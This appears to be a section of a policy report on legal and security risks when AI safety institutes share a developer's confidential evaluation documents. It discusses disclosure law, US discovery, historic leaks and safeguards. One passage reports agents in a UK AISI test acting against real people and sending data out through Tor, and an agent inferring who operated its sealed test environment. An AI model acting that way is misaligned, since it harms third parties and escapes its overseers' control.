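| Evaluator | Main ground for refusal | Could the public interest require release? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Section 41 | Only through the defence to breach of confidence | Refusal |
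| CAISI | Exemption 4 | No | Refusal, if the developer has kept the documents private |
| EU AI Office | Commercial interests | Yes | Refusal, or release with passages removed |

Whether the Office can refuse to release the documents also depends on who sent them. If UK AISI did, the Office could argue that releasing them would harm relations with Britain, and no public interest can override that ground for refusal. The argument would be much weaker if the developer sent them directly.

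A release in one place can also weaken protection elsewhere. Once the Office has published a passage, the developer can no longer claim to keep it private, so Exemption 4 and section 41 would probably stop covering it.

### Lawsuits and American discovery

Discovery lets a party to an American lawsuit demand relevant documents from its opponent, within limits of cost and proportionality. If victims of the attack sued the developer, they could ask for everything the company had sent to UK AISI and everything the institute had sent back, without approaching a government.

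A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, also lets American courts order people in the United States to produce evidence for foreign proceedings. The leading case is *Intel v. AMD* (2004). The chipmaker AMD had complained to the European Commission that its larger rival Intel was abusing its market power. AMD asked a court in California for documents Intel had produced in an unrelated American lawsuit. The Commission had declined to seek the documents itself and told the Supreme Court that it did not want this kind of help.

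The Supreme Court ruled that the lower court had the power to help AMD. The Commission counted as a "tribunal" because it decides cases, and a company that complains to it has enough of an interest to apply. The Commission did not need to have begun formal proceedings, and it did not matter whether EU law would have let AMD obtain the documents. But the Court left the decision to the judge, who should consider:

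- whether the foreign authority can get the evidence itself
- whether it would welcome the help
- whether the applicant is trying to avoid foreign limits on gathering evidence
- how burdensome the request is

The lower court then refused AMD's request entirely.

The Commission also decides cases under the AI Act, so a business that builds products on the developer's model and complains to the EU AI Office could try the same thing. The business could not use the statute against CAISI, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the American government is not a "person" who must respond, so the developer is the easier target.

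American judges have disagreed about whether companies must produce in litigation the documents they prepared for foreign antitrust authorities. In the *Vitamins* litigation, a federal court in Washington ordered manufacturers in 2002 to produce their submissions to foreign authorities over the European Commission's objection. In *Rubber Chemicals* (2007), a California court refused to make the chemical company Flexsys reveal its communications with the Commission about leniency. The court relied on comity, the respect that courts show to the laws and interests of other countries.

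The court also favoured secrecy in *Payment Card* (2010). American merchants suing Visa and MasterCard over card fees wanted the Commission's formal charges and the record of a hearing in Brussels. One judge ordered the documents disclosed, but a more senior judge reversed the order. The merchants already had a lot of evidence, and the Commission had explained that disclosure would make companies less willing to cooperate with it.

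None of these rulings binds other courts. The later two suggest that UK AISI should tell the judge promptly if it objects to disclosure, since a court cannot weigh an interest that nobody has explained. They also offer little protection to ordinary business records. The developer's safeguard designs existed before UK AISI saw them, so a plaintiff can demand them whether or not the company shared them. Sharing mainly creates risk for documents that would not otherwise exist, such as UK AISI's report and the developer's reply.

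A waiver that lets agencies talk to each other does not seem to have decided any of the three cases. The American model waiver preserves the company's rights against everyone else. A waiver could still weaken a comity argument, because a foreign authority that has already sent a document to several governments may find it harder to convince a judge that secrecy is essential.

A developer should remove its lawyers' advice from documents before sending them to any evaluator, because sharing that advice can forfeit the right to withhold it in later lawsuits. Qwest, a telephone company, gave American investigators about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that by doing so Qwest had lost the right to withhold them from shareholders who were suing it. Most federal appeals courts take the same view.

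The Commission responded to discovery in American lawsuits by letting leniency applicants make their statements orally, so that they would have no written copy to hand over. UK AISI could likewise explain its most sensitive conclusions in a meeting, although an oral briefing makes misunderstandings more likely.

Authorities can also help plaintiffs by what they publish. Until 2015 the Commission had generally avoided disclosing what leniency applicants told it, according to PLMJ's *The Protection of Information Contained in Leniency Applications* (2015). That January, an EU court let it publish a fuller version of an old cartel decision despite objections from two of the companies, Akzo Nobel and Evonik Degussa. The court found that the new details could help victims prove their losses, according to *Publication of a detailed non confidential version of a cartel decision* by Cartel Damage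 Claims, which brings such claims and so had an interest in the result. If the EU AI Office fined the developer, the published decision could similarly help people suing over the same weakness.

### The informant whom the Commission exposed

*Adams v Commission* (1985) shows how an authority can reveal a secret without meaning to. In February 1973, Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the European Commission about illegal practices in the company's vitamin business and asked it to keep his name out of the matter. He then sent internal documents.

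In October 1974 Commission officials gave Roche copies of some of these documents, and the company worked out that Adams was the likely source. *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012) recounts that Roche's lawyer told the Commission that criminal charges were possible, but officials thought the lawyer might be bluffing. Nobody warned Adams, and Swiss police arrested him on 31 December, when he returned to the country for a holiday. They held him until March, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In February 1975 a Commission official confirmed to Roche's lawyer that Adams was the informant.

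A Swiss court convicted Adams of economic espionage and betraying trade secrets. Meanwhile, the Commission's case against Roche had succeeded (Donnez, 1980, *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*). The Commission fined the company in 1976, and the Court of Justice upheld most of the decision.

Adams sued the Commission for damages. The Court of Justice found that the Commission had broken its duty of confidentiality to him by handing over documents that identified him, and that it should have done everything possible to warn him. But the Court halved his compensation, partly because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him and had gone back to Switzerland. Fabri calls this unjust, arguing that informants have no right to follow a confidential investigation and have good reason to keep their distance from it. Fabri is right about the warning,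 since only the Commission knew what Roche's lawyer had told it.

The money came slowly. The Commission had voluntarily paid £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984), the record of British parliamentary proceedings. After the judgment, the Court gave the two sides nine months to agree on a sum, according to a minister in Hansard (1986).

An AI evaluator could expose a worried employee by sharing a document the employee had provided. Removing the name would not help if only five engineers had received that version of the file. Before sending a document, UK AISI should ask the source which details could identify them. If those details are too important to remove, it should send a summary instead.

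### The dispute over the Irish drafts

In October 2021, noyb published the Irish privacy regulator's draft decision on Facebook, which proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, according to The Irish Times' *DPC asks NOYB to remove draft decision on Facebook from website*. The regulator called the publication a "flagrant breach" of a binding promise.

The regulator then gave noyb one working day to provide a non-disclosure agreement or lose its chance to comment on the case. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called this "procedural blackmail" in a statement by the group, which reported the regulator to Austria's anti-corruption prosecutors. JURIST's *Europe digital rights group sues Ireland data regulator for corruption* (2021) adds that noyb thought the secrecy would benefit Facebook, since the other regulators might reject the Irish draft. They did object, and Facebook's fine eventually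 reached €210 million. No prosecution of the Irish regulator appears to have followed.

Whether this was a leak is debatable. Noyb received the draft officially from the Austrian authority, and the dispute was over whose law governed it afterwards. UK AISI could have a similar problem in Brussels, because a developer facing a fine would normally have access to the EU AI Office's file, which might include UK AISI's blunt remarks about the company.

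### The theft from the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, disclosed a cyberattack while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Kemp and Hennop (2020) reported in *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* that the attackers had reached documents about the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. The companies said their own systems were untouched. Moderna later acknowledged that attackers had also accessed its documents, according to Mezher (2021) in *Cyberattack*.

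EMA found that the attackers had broken into only one of its applications, and it contacted the companies concerned. In January 2021, some of the stolen material appeared online, including internal emails from November about the vaccine reviews. EMA warned that the attackers had altered some of the messages in a way that could damage trust in vaccines.

Someone who stole UK AISI's report could alter it before publishing it, for example by changing 70 successful attempts in 100 to seven, or by inventing an official who dismissed the danger. Digital signatures would let the evaluators show that a published version was false without releasing the real one. Each evaluator should keep a signed copy, because a denial from the agency that lost the file may not convince people.

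### How often agencies leak each other's information

Nobody appears to publish a count of leaks from exchanges between agencies. The cases that are easiest to confirm come mostly from policing and intelligence. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, *The New York Times* published photographs of evidence that British police had shared with American officials. The police stopped sending information about the attack, then resumed within about a day, after receiving new assurances. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American NSA, took a much larger collection, including tens of thousands of secret British intelligence documents that he could access because the two countries shared them.

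| Case | Who lost control of the material | Had another agency supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1974–75 | The European Commission | No, an employee of the company had |
| Snowden, 2013 | The American NSA | Yes, for the British documents |
| Manchester, 2017 | American officials | Yes, British police |
| Medicines Agency, 2020 | The agency itself | No, companies had supplied the vaccine files |
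| Irish draft, 2021 | Disputed | Yes, the Irish regulator |

Only the Irish draft came from an exchange between antitrust or privacy authorities, and it concerned one authority's reasoning, not trade secrets. Antitrust authorities have cooperated for decades, and it is encouraging that there is no well-known case of one leaking company secrets it received from a foreign counterpart.

The evidence is also incomplete. An agency may not notice a leak, or may settle the matter privately, and a competitor who receives a stolen file has no reason to disclose it. Many antitrust exchanges are conversations, which leave fewer records to steal. The material in part (d) would also attract more capable thieves than a merger file does.

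Fears of leaks are far more common than recorded leaks. Leniency applicants worry that shared evidence will reach their customers' lawyers. Thurnherr warns that leaked test results could point hostile governments or criminals towards promising lines of research. This is plausible, but Thurnherr does not report that it has happened in the International Network. There appears to be no public record of one AI evaluator leaking another's confidential results.

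### Security at UK AISI

In July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, which also raised questions about the institute's own defences. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The agents did not attack the institute's other systems, and the public account mentions no loss of developers' documents.

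The causes still matter to anyone who sends UK AISI confidential information. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring caught the traffic, and AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test as it ran.

The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

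These changes mostly control what an agent can do during a test. A foreign partner would also want to know who can open stored reports and how the institute protects its backups. In an earlier experiment, in April 2026, UK AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out part of the institute's research history. UK AISI should therefore keep other governments' reports on systems that no model under test can reach.

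### Why each recipient adds risk

If each of three agencies holding part (d) had a 2 percent chance of losing it in any year, the chance that all three would keep it safe for a year would be 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94. The chance of at least one loss would therefore be about 6 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

Keeping the file longer raises the chance of a loss, as adding recipients does. The chance is about 1.5 percent if all three agencies delete the file after three months, and about 26 percent if they keep it for five years.

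This calculation assumes that the agencies are equally secure, that the danger stays constant and that one loss does not make another more likely. Real agencies differ in security, and the weakest one adds the most risk. If two agencies each have a 1 percent annual risk of a loss and a third has a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one loss in a year is almost 12 percent, most of it from the third. Agencies may also use the same software, so a single flaw could expose all of them at once. Sharing software makes separate losses less likely than calculated, but makes a combined loss possible.

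Governments can limit the number of recipients by law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October 2026 the British government committed, under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. That is still 35 countries besides Britain. Such a list excludes unsuitable recipients, but officials must still decide which of the remaining recipients need a particular file.

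### Safeguards and their limits

Sending less detail is the only safeguard that helps against reuse, records requests, lawsuits and theft alike, because the recipient can't misuse, disclose or lose details it never received. Thurnherr suggests that evaluators could sometimes share a less detailed version of a report they would otherwise withhold. But the recipient then has to trust the sender's judgement or repeat the work.

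Read-only access suits the technical documents in part (b). A CAISI specialist could read them on a screen in a British office, or through a secure connection that blocks copying, and UK AISI would keep the only file. No software can stop someone from photographing a screen, however. Read-only access can also reduce exposure to records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that research data an agency had a right to obtain, but had never obtained, were not agency records. The specialist's notes would still be records. Showing the documents is still a disclosure, so UK AISI would need the same legal basis as for sending them.

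An access log records who opened a document and when. It can deter careless staff and help investigators, but it usually reveals a theft only afterwards, and only if somebody reads the log. Giving each recipient a copy with slightly different wording would help identify the source of a leak. UK AISI should not vary the numbers or the technical instructions, because an error in them could mislead a colleague.

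Markings prevent innocent mistakes. A useful marking states who supplied the document, what the recipient may use it for, who may read it and when to delete it. It should also separate the developer's information from the agency's own, so that an official answering a records request can see which exemptions might apply. A marking cannot override a court order. Officials also soon ignore markings that appear on every page of every document.

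According to the arithmetic above, deletion works well, but agencies cannot always do it. Public-records laws require them to keep some documents, and a party to a lawsuit generally must not destroy evidence. In Britain, officials commit an offence if they destroy a requested record to avoid disclosing it. The evaluators should therefore agree on a deletion date before the transfer and check that their own rules allow it. They must also delete backups and working copies, which people often forget.

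Notice is useful when the sender can still act on it. If a court is about to order disclosure, UK AISI needs enough time to object. If hackers steal part (d), the developer needs to know within hours so that it can block the method. The Commission had weeks to warn Adams and did nothing, so a named official should be responsible for sending warnings, even when the threat may be a bluff.

Liability gives the victim some compensation and the agency a reason to take care. The EU institutions must pay for damage they cause unlawfully, as Adams eventually established. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had explicitly promised to protect. Suing a foreign government is harder, because states are often immune from claims in another country's courts. A developer should therefore settle in its agreement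 with UK AISI who pays if CAISI or the EU AI Office loses the documents.

Financial penalties are a weak deterrent for a public body because it pays them with taxpayers' money. The risk of losing access to further information may work better. The Manchester police, for example, stopped sharing information until they received new assurances. After a leak, UK AISI could stop sending technical documents and attack details but still send urgent warnings, so that the penalty would not endanger the public.

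For part (d), a quick repair reduces the risk more than any of these measures. Once the developer has blocked the method on every version of the model it still offers, a stolen copy is much less dangerous, unless the method also works on other companies' models.
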